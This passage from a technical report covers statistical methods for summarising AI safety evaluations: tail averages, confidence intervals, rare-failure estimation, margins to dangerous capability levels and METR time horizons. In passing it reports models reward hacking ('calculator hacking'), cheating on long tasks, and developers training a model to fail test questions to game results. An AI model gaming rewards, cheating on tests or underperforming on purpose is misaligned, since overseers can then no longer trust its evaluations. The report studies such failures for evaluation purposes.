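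The scores also have no natural unit. Abhishek and colleagues stress that they are not probabilities of real-world harm and call them "ordinally meaningful", meaning that only their order counts. But ES is an average, so it also depends on the distances between scores. Before taking logarithms, the researchers computed a combined harm score between 0 and 1 that sorts answers in the same order as log-risk. On that scale, ES is 0.971 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.967 for Qwen3 235B. On the log-risk scale, it is 3.868 and 3.895, so the two models swap places although no answer or rating has changed. Value at risk does not have this problem, because changing the scale without changing the order leaves the same prompt at a given quantile.

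Stretching matters most near the top of the scale. With the constant the researchers chose, a harm score of 0.99 adds 4.6 to log-risk and a score of 1 adds 13.8. If one of the worst 46 prompts moved from 0.99 to 1 on a single type of harm, ES would rise by 0.2, which is most of the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evaluators who average high capability scores also have to decide whether the step from 90 to 100 is worth as much as the step from 50 to 60.

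A model can also get a low harm score in SHARP by refusing to answer, even if it would be useless to an ordinary user or would comply after a second request.

### Confidence intervals for a tail average

Evaluators can also calculate an interval for ES without a bootstrap. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simple formula. Replace every score below value at risk, v, with v itself, and take the standard deviation of the resulting list. Then

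standard error of ES = standard deviation of max(xᵢ, v) / ((1 − α) × √n),

where n is the number of scores and α is the tail level. For a 95% interval, go 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, its value at risk at 95% is 60, and the worst 50 scores average 75 with a standard deviation of 10. After every score below 60 is replaced with 60, the full list of scores has a standard deviation of about 3.96, so the standard error is 3.96 / (0.05 × √1,000) ≈ 2.5. The estimated ES is therefore 75, give or take 5 (two standard errors). With 100 tasks and the same pattern of scores, it would be 75, give or take 16.

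The formula is unreliable for the two invented models because each has only ten tasks. At a tail level of 80%, ES is estimated from each model's two highest scores, which are too few to show much about the shape of the tail. Model B's ES is 78, give or take 80, on a scale that ends at 100. Model A's is 58.5, give or take 5, but that margin is small because its two highest scores happen to be 58 and 59.

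The formula is an approximation for large samples. Chen and colleagues also describe cautious alternatives that hold for any sample size. One of them uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, the true share of scores below any level is then within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the measured share. For 1,000 tasks, that is 4.3 percentage points, which is nearly all of a 5% tail, so we would have to allow for most of the tail being at the maximum score. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the estimate of ES is 75, but the upper bound would be above 96. Chen and colleagues also use a second, tighter bound, but a guarantee without approximations generally requires many more tasks.

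All these intervals treat the tasks as a random sample from some wider set. They don't account for errors by the judges, weak elicitation or differences between the test and real use.

### Failures too rare to see

A bootstrap resamples only the outcomes observed in the test, so if the most dangerous behaviour never appeared there, it will not appear in any of the 10,000 repetitions.

Suppose a model produces no harmful outputs in 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. So at 95% confidence, evaluators can only rule out rates above about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in a million, evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure.

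How much an unseen failure matters for ES depends on the tail level. Suppose the worst 5% of observed scores average 60, but an unseen 0.3% of outcomes would score 100. ES at 95% would be about (4.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100) / 5 = 62.4, only slightly higher than the 60 estimated from the test. ES at 99.9% would be 100.

One response is to collect a very large sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. For 20 known kinds, they predicted how often each would occur after release and later compared the predictions with actual use.

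Across 60 such comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way for the model to earn reward in training without doing the intended work. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. More samples would not have corrected these errors, because the extra conversations would have used the same flawed simulation.

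For much rarer events, direct sampling takes too many trials, so researchers have adapted methods from engineering and physics that estimate small probabilities with fewer trials.

### Extrapolating from the highest results

Extreme-value theory describes how the highest values in a sample grow as the sample gets larger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses it to predict how bad the worst prompt among tens of thousands will be, based on a test of at most 1,000 prompts. The method has four steps.

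1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that an output shows the behaviour in question. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. It can be above zero even for a prompt that the model has refused every time so far.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. For many distributions, the far end of this plot is close to a straight line, so fit one.
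4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the number of prompts expected in use, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

Here is an invented example with two points instead of ten. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest elicitation probability is 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴, and the highest is 0.001, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter while the share of prompts fell from 1% to 0.1%. On a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter again with every further factor of ten:

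| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability at or above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |

The last two rows are forecasts. A developer whose test found no prompt with a success rate above 0.1% would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared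 with 34% for the extreme-value method.

These errors are partly due to how harm was measured. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. When they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content, the average error was only about 1.5-fold, though this experiment was smaller.

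The method relies on just ten data points, and the researchers checked it only up to about a thousand times the number of prompts they had tested. It also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which would not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

### Importance sampling

A different approach is to make the rare event common and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this idea, called importance sampling, to repeated outputs for one prompt. They create an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by

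w = probability of this output under the original model / probability of this output under the altered copy.

The average of w × h, where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, estimates the original model's probability of a harmful output. The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every harmful output that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs and the copy once in five. Among 500 outputs from the copy, about 100 are harmful. If each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 outputs from the original model, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful output. In practice the weights vary, and the estimate is unreliable if a few outputs with large weights dominate it. Angell and colleagues therefore try many altered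 copies and choose one that keeps this variation low.

One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs. The direct samples also show why testing each request only once is misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

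Small changes in wording had a large effect. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the tested model. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million for the original request to 19% for the worst paraphrase. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what users will get from slightly different prompts.

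Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling only where 10,000 samples contained at least one harmful output. Some of their estimates are far lower than the ones they checked, down to a few in a trillion, and nobody has verified those. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on a model available only through a company's website or API.

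The same approach can work for prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a procedure that learns which inputs a model is likely to get wrong, samples more of those, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. The failure rates of several models with accuracy above 99.9% differed by a factor of up to 2.4. For one model that failed on 0.0254% of inputs, direct sampling would need about 39 million trials to reach the typical relative error of 1% that the researchers report.

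### Successive conditioning

A third method splits one very unlikely event into several steps that are each fairly likely. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to study models that generate far too much text or repeat themselves endlessly. For example, they measured severity by response length and asked how often it reaches 20,000 tokens.

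1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of each response.
2. Keep the most severe 10%. The lowest severity among them becomes the first level.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts behind these 100 responses. Accept a change only if the new response is still at or above the level, and continue until there are again 1,000 samples. A correction keeps their mix the same as among prompts drawn at random, apart from the requirement to reach the level.
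4. Keep the most severe 10% of these for the next level, and repeat until the target is within reach.

The probability of reaching the target is the product of the probabilities of the steps. One test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a target of 20,000 tokens and intermediate levels of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The estimated probability of each intermediate step was 0.1, and 33.5% of the last set of samples reached the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%, or about one prompt in 3,000. The test used 3,700 responses. An evaluator who sampled that many responses directly would expect to see the event about once, and would have a 29% chance of not seeing it at all.

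This method needs only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, for which they estimated a probability of 1.3%. In four settings where direct sampling was feasible, the average of five runs agreed with the direct sampling result. They make no claims about accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

Their figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts are strings of random tokens. The researchers made the prompts by drawing random points in the space where a second, usually smaller model represents its vocabulary, and converting each point to the nearest tokens. Even a perfect estimate of a tail depends on the distribution of prompts, and changing the second model changes that distribution and can greatly change the result. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was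 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another.

### From tail probabilities to tail averages

None of these three studies reports ES. They estimate the probability that an outcome reaches a set severity, or the value of a certain quantile. But all three methods could also estimate a tail average.

| Method | What varies | What the researchers estimated | How to obtain a tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
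| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts | Highest elicitation probability; share of prompts above a chosen one | Average the fitted curve over the tail |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs to one prompt | Probability of a harmful output | Weight graded scores instead of yes/no labels |
| Successive conditioning (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts | Probability of reaching a set severity | Average the samples beyond a level |

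In the extrapolation example above, the worst 0.1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%. Averaging the fitted curve over these prompts gives an ES of about 0.3% at a tail level of 99.9%, though this estimate depends heavily on a part of the curve for which there are no data.

Importance sampling doesn't need yes/no labels, although Angell and colleagues used them. Their judge for harmful requests gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful, which brings back a cutoff. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that are valid for any function of the output, including the one that defines ES. The paper samples from a small model that writes children's stories, steers it towards unusually difficult text, and pools the samples from several strengths of steering. If weighted samples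 showed that a model scores 1 with a probability of 0.01% and 0.5 with a probability of 0.1%, its ES at 99.9% would be (0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.55.

Successive conditioning is already the closest method to estimating ES. Its levels are quantiles, and the samples beyond a level represent the tail, so their mean estimates ES. In the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the worst 0.1% of prompts all produced at least 8,118 tokens, and a third of them reached 20,000, so their average must be between about 12,100 and 20,000. The upper limit exists only because the researchers stopped responses just after 20,000 tokens. With a cap like this, evaluators can estimate the probability of reaching the target but not how far beyond it responses would have gone.

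### Errors in the dangerous direction

These methods can fail in different directions. A search for rare failures that finds none gives an estimate of exactly zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an early study of the problem, avoids this by fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculating the probability from that. This works even when no known prompt triggers the behaviour, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits.

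Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the best method depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are weighted. They used very small models to compare estimates of events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method, a form of successive conditioning on internal activity, usually did best when both kinds of error counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method from 2024 could do better because it tends to overestimate.

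One of the penalties they discuss is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate that is ten times too high, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite at zero and lets evaluators choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. Such a penalty suits rule-out tests, where an underestimate is the worse mistake.

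### Controlling a tail average

Besides estimating ES, developers can try to keep it below a target. Chen and colleagues do this with conformal risk control, a family of methods that use a sample of labelled cases to set a filter. The model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates how harmful each one is. The filter discards every answer rated above a certain level. If none are left, the model declines to respond.

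To set the level, the researchers have people rate candidate answers to a sample of prompts. For each possible level, they take each prompt's worst rating among the answers that pass the filter, calculate the ES of these ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. They then raise the level as far as they can while this bound stays within the target. Suppose the target is an ES of 0.30 and the standard error is 0.02, which gives a margin of 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.033 at 95% confidence. A strict filter with an estimated ES of 0.25 is acceptable because its upper bound is 0.283, but a looser filter with an estimated ES of 0.28 has an upper bound of 0.313, which exceeds the target.

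With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the true ES of the human ratings is guaranteed to be within the target. This holds even if the automatic scorer often disagrees with people, although a poor scorer makes the filter discard more good answers. Like the standard error formula, the main version of the guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large sample.

The guarantee assumes that the rated prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. This assumption is reasonable for a service whose users change slowly. It fails when an attacker searches for prompts that get past the filter. Those prompts may have been almost absent from the sample, so the ES over the attacker's prompts can be far above the target.

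## How can distance from a dangerous capability level be summarised?

Expected shortfall describes how high a model's top scores are, but not how close they come to a level that would worry a developer. The margin measures that distance by subtracting the capability score from a reference danger level. If the danger level is 60, a score of 45 gives a margin of 15 and a score of 70 gives a margin of −10. A pass/fail verdict would show only that the first score is below the danger level and the second is above it.

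A single margin describes one test, and scores change as people find better prompts and tools. The expected minimum margin adapts ecologists' expected minimum population size to capability scores. It is the smallest margin reached during the assessment period, averaged over possible futures or over repetitions of a test campaign.

AI evaluators already use simpler measures of this kind, which give a single distance from the dangerous level rather than an average over many futures. Gekker and colleagues advise testing both at the dangerous level and within a certain margin of it, to see how models progress towards it. In an example protocol from 2024, METR wanted developers to be able to describe their safety buffers on a continuous scale. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer.

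### An example with four futures

Suppose a developer tests a model three times in the year after its release, each time with the best tools then available. The four futures in this example are equally likely.

| Future | Scores in the three tests | Highest score | Smallest margin, danger level 60 | Smallest margin, danger level 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 40, 35 | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 40, 58, 50 | 58 | 2 | −1 |
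| 3 | 45, 50, 70 | 70 | −10 | −13 |
| 4 | 20, 25, 30 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Average | | 49.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |

At a danger level of 60, the expected minimum margin is 10.5 and the chance of reaching the level is 25%. Lowering the level to 57 doubles that chance to 50%, because a single score, 58, lies between the two levels. The expected minimum margin falls by 3, the same amount as the level.

This is true in general. Let r be the danger level and M the highest score in a given future. The margin is smallest when the score is highest, so the smallest margin is r − M, and its average is

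expected minimum margin = r − E[M].

For two models with highest scores M₁ and M₂, the difference between their expected minimum margins is

(r − E[M₁]) − (r − E[M₂]) = E[M₂] − E[M₁].

The danger level cancels out when models are compared, so moving it never changes their ranking. Moving the level can change the ranking if models are ranked by their chance of reaching it. For example, suppose the model in the table is model C, and model D has a highest score of 50 in every future. Model C is more likely to reach a level of 60 (25% against 0%), but model D is more likely to reach a level of 50 (100% against 50%).

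The formula also works when the danger level is uncertain. If experts think 50 and 70 are equally likely to be the true level, the average level is 60 and model C's expected minimum margin is still 10.5. But the proof assumes the level stays fixed during the assessment period. If defences improve from one test to the next, the timing of the high scores also matters, and the ranking can change.

The ranking of models is stable because the danger level cancels out when they are compared, but this also means that the level adds nothing to the comparison beyond the expected highest score. Critics raised the same objection to the SAFE index, which uses one target for every species. The danger level affects only the sign and size of the margin, where its choice matters as much as the choice of any cutoff.

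### When safe futures offset dangerous ones

The main objection to the expected minimum margin is that a large margin in one future can offset a dangerous score in another. Model C passes the danger level in a quarter of its futures and model D never does, but model C looks slightly safer because its expected minimum margin is 10.5 and model D's is 10. If model C's score peaked at 10 instead of 30 in its safest future, its expected minimum margin would rise to 15.5, although its dangerous future would be just as bad.

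One remedy is the expected overshoot, E[max(M − r, 0)], which is the average amount by which the highest score exceeds the danger level, counting futures that stay below that level as zero. Another is the expected shortfall (ES) of the smallest margin, which averages that margin over only the worst futures. The table uses the worst quarter, which here is a single future.

| Danger level 60 | Model C | Model D |
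|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum margin | 10.5 | 10 |
| Chance of reaching the level | 25% | 0% |
| Expected overshoot | 2.5 | 0 |
| ES of the smallest margin, worst quarter | −10 | 10 |

Both remedies rank model C as more dangerous. The overshoot also changes smoothly with the level, and never by more than the level does. For example, when the level drops to 57, model C's overshoot rises from 2.5 to 3.5. But the level no longer cancels out, so the ranking can depend on it. At a level of 30, the overshoot would be 19.5 for model C and 20 for model D, which would rank model D as more dangerous.

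The ES of the smallest margin keeps the stable ranking, because moving the level by 3 moves every smallest margin, and therefore their tail average, by 3. However, it requires choosing a tail level, which affects the result. For model C, the worst half of the futures gives −4 and the worst quarter gives −10. It also requires many futures, since a 5% tail contains only five out of 100, and no developer has a model of AI progress as well tested as ecologists' models of births and deaths.

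### A scale with equal steps

All of these averages assume that equal steps on the scale mean equal changes in ability. For 10 points above the danger level to cancel 10 points below it, the two distances have to be comparable. Equal steps in degrees Celsius are equal changes in temperature, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has this property. A higher benchmark score is usually evidence of a better model, but a small increase in score could reflect a huge or trivial increase in ability. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent might be all that matters, while in scientific discovery even a low success rate could be transformative.

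Researchers can try to build a better scale by fitting one to many benchmarks at once. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a score of 88% places a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% places it one unit below. Lewis objects that the size of the steps comes from the assumed S-shaped curve, and that other curves can fit the data just as well.

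A single scale can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering version of the index, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Which model is closer to a danger level therefore depends on whether that level refers to software engineering or to general ability.

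### Scores graded by difficulty

METR's protocol called for a "continuous and 'evenly-spaced' metric" of dangerous capabilities instead of a single threshold. With such a metric, developers could forecast how ability grows with more computing power and see how close they are to needing new safeguards. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by the time they take a human. Level 0 contains tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. An evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get a total L, and converts it into hours:

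H = 4^L / 60.

METR illustrates the method with several invented profiles. Here are three of them, with descriptive names added:

| Task length | Gradual decline | Sudden drop | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 0% | 30% |
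| 64–256 hours | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| **L** | 3.34 | 4.47 | 3.70 |
| **H** | 1.7 hours | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

The model with the sudden drop is the most capable by this score. But the model with the long tail completes a fifth of the longest tasks. METR's example of such a task is finding a vulnerability in a network, writing a worm that exploits it and turning the network into a botnet. The long-tail model's failures on easy tasks offset these successes in the sum.

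*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), describes another way to read such a profile. It plots success rates against difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses a set rate, such as 10%. At a rate of 50%, the model with the gradual decline and the model with the long tail both reach tasks of 1 to 4 hours. At 10%, the model with the gradual decline reaches tasks of 4 to 16 hours, while the model with the long tail still succeeds more than 10% of the time on the hardest tasks in the test.

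METR acknowledged that human working time is "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model or how relevant the task is to risk. METR had also not yet checked whether the score rises smoothly with computing power.

### Task-length horizons

A year later, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed the task-length horizon at a 50% success rate, which has since become its best-known measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run a model six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts success from the time a human expert needs. We can write such a curve as

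P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β).

The choice of q makes a large difference. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models in February and March 2026 at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. This eightfold gap implies that β is 2/3, which lets us calculate horizons for other success rates. Suppose the danger level is 40 hours, or one working week, and we measure the margin in doublings, the number of times the horizon would have to double to reach that level.

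| Success rate | Horizon | Margin in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44 seconds | 11.7 |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 4.7 |
| 50% | 12 hours | 1.7 |
| 10% | 324 hours | −3.0 |

The first and last rows are extrapolations far beyond what METR measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the table shows that the same model can be far below the danger level or well past it, depending on how reliable it has to be.

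An attacker who can retry freely may need only a low success rate, but retrying helps less than a 50% horizon suggests. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve 97% of the tasks at least once, but GPT-5 solved only about two thirds of them at all.

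### Horizons in hours and in doublings

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Lewis points out that if each extra hour represented the same gain in capability, that one step would be larger than all earlier progress combined. METR therefore tracks how long horizons take to double.

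*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a margin of 1.7 doublings lasts about six months and one of 4.7 doublings about 17 months. Faisal's article doesn't give the success rate for week-long tasks, so readers cannot tell which of these margins has run out.

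Measuring distance in doublings instead of hours can reverse which of two models ranks closer to danger, although moving the danger level cannot. Suppose the first model's horizon peaks at 4 hours in every future, the second's is equally likely to peak at 1 hour or 12 hours, and the danger level is 32 hours. In hours, the expected minimum margin is 28 for the first model and 25.5 for the second, so the second is closer to danger. In doublings, the margins are 3 and 3.2, so the first is closer.

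One doubling of the time horizon can also be much harder than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

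The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a plausible systematic error in these times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor has the same effect as moving the danger level, so it doesn't change the ranking of models but can remove most of a margin of 1.7 doublings.

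The largest discrepancy comes from the choice of tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of about five doublings. The exact ratios are debatable because Naam estimated METR horizons from Epoch's index rather than measuring them directly. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messy ones. If a danger level refers to real research or a real attack, a margin based on clean tasks is probably smaller than the true margin, which at least errs on the side of caution.

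### The best of several attempts

Evaluators who have several attempts by the same model can estimate an expected minimum margin without simulating futures. Over k attempts, this margin is the danger level r minus the expected best-of-k score, which is the average score an attacker would get by making k attempts and keeping the best one.

To estimate this score from m attempts, sort the results from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₘ. Then

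expected best of k = Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(m, k), with i running from k to m.

Each weight is the chance that xᵢ is the highest of k results picked at random, which happens when the other k − 1 all come from the i − 1 results below it. If every result is 0 or 1, this reduces to the earlier formula for at least one success in k attempts. For five invented attempts that score 20, 30, 35, 50 and 70, the results are:

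| Attempts k | Expected best score | Expected minimum margin, danger level 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 19 |
| 2 | 53 | 7 |
| 3 | 60.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 66 | −6 |
| 5 | 70 | −10 |

More attempts can only shrink the margin, just as a longer assessment period can in ecology. Like expected shortfall (ES), the expected best-of-k score gives extra weight to high results, but it has no sharp boundary between the tail and the rest. With k = 20 and a large sample, the top 5% of attempts receive 64% of the weight.

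A best-of-k score assumes that the attacker can recognise the best attempt. This is reasonable for hacking, where a successful break-in is obvious, but much less reasonable for a novice choosing among five laboratory protocols.

The highest of several scores is partly luck, as with Anthropic's snapshots. Although a lucky attempt can do real damage, getting favourable test questions by chance doesn't make a model more capable. If a model takes three independent tests that each have a typical error of 7 points, its highest score will be about 6 points above its true ability on average. With ten tests, the excess is about 11 points. Expected minimum margins are therefore comparable only between models that have taken the same number of tests.

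Tests that leave out repeated attempts overstate how far a model is from a dangerous capability level. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the evaluator uses the best. It considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities to be low.

### Safety buffers

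A safety buffer is a margin that a developer promises to keep. Anthropic stated its sixfold buffer in terms of scaling, not test scores, so evaluators had to know how scores rise with scale. Sixfold growth is about 2.6 doublings. To stay under a danger level of 60 after that growth, a model must score below 47 today if each doubling adds 5 points to the capability score, or below 34 if each doubling adds 10.

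Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it could not make this conversion reliably. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Calculating an expected minimum margin for future models requires such predictions for many possible futures instead of one.

METR's protocol was more cautious. Evaluators would adjust a model's score upwards to allow for further scaling and better elicitation before comparing it with the danger level. METR suggested a very conservative limit of one hour, below which it thought a model was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. Models passed that limit long ago, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

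Developers still describe some distances in words. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a model meets this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. After reading METR's investigation of the company, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Since the threshold is a ratio of two speeds, Anthropic could instead have published an estimate such as "1.7 times, with a range from 1.3 to 2.2".

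### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A more capable model could not score higher, so its margin would be the same.

If the danger level is below the maximum score, a saturated test still shows that a model has passed the danger level, but not by how much. If the danger level is above the maximum, the margin is always positive and falsely reassuring. Suppose the tests in the example with four futures had no tasks hard enough to produce a score above 55. The highest scores in the four futures would then be 40, 55, 55 and 30. The expected minimum margin would rise from 10.5 to 15, and the chance of reaching 60 would drop from 25% to zero, because the ceiling excludes the high scores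 that matter most for this measure.

Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but estimates of them become very uncertain once a model saturates the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the danger level were 40 hours, the model could be anywhere from 2.9 doublings below it to 0.7 above. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it could not have measured a margin from a 40-hour level directly.

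METR's 2024 protocol advised evaluators to run all the tasks again if the interval included the threshold, or else to treat the model as above it. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks. The expanded task set announced in METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. Longer tasks also give models more opportunity to cheat. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

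Adding harder tasks can restore the measurement if old and new scores remain comparable. METR designed its difficulty levels partly to keep them comparable. Each level has a fixed total weight, so adding tasks to an existing level should not change a model's expected score. Adding a new top level can change it. In METR's example, including the longest tasks raises the long-tail model's score from 2.1 to 2.8 hours but leaves the other two models' scores unchanged. After adding a level, evaluators therefore have to recalculate older models' margins before comparing them with those of new models.

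## Which summaries are hardest to game?

A developer games an evaluation by improving the reported number without reducing the danger. Continuous summaries prevent some forms of gaming but not others. The developer could

- change a score, for instance by training the model to fail at one test question while it can still do similar tasks;
- change the test set by adding or removing tasks;
- put less effort into elicitation;
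- change the metric or the cutoff after seeing the results.

Evaluators can skew results even when acting in good faith. They often have to pick one of several defensible scaffolds or cutoffs, and those who hope to release the model may unknowingly favor the choice that makes release easier.

### Investors with a limit on VaR

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled investors who must keep their value at risk (VaR) below a set level but can otherwise trade as they like. In the model, these investors insure against moderate losses but leave the worst losses uninsured.

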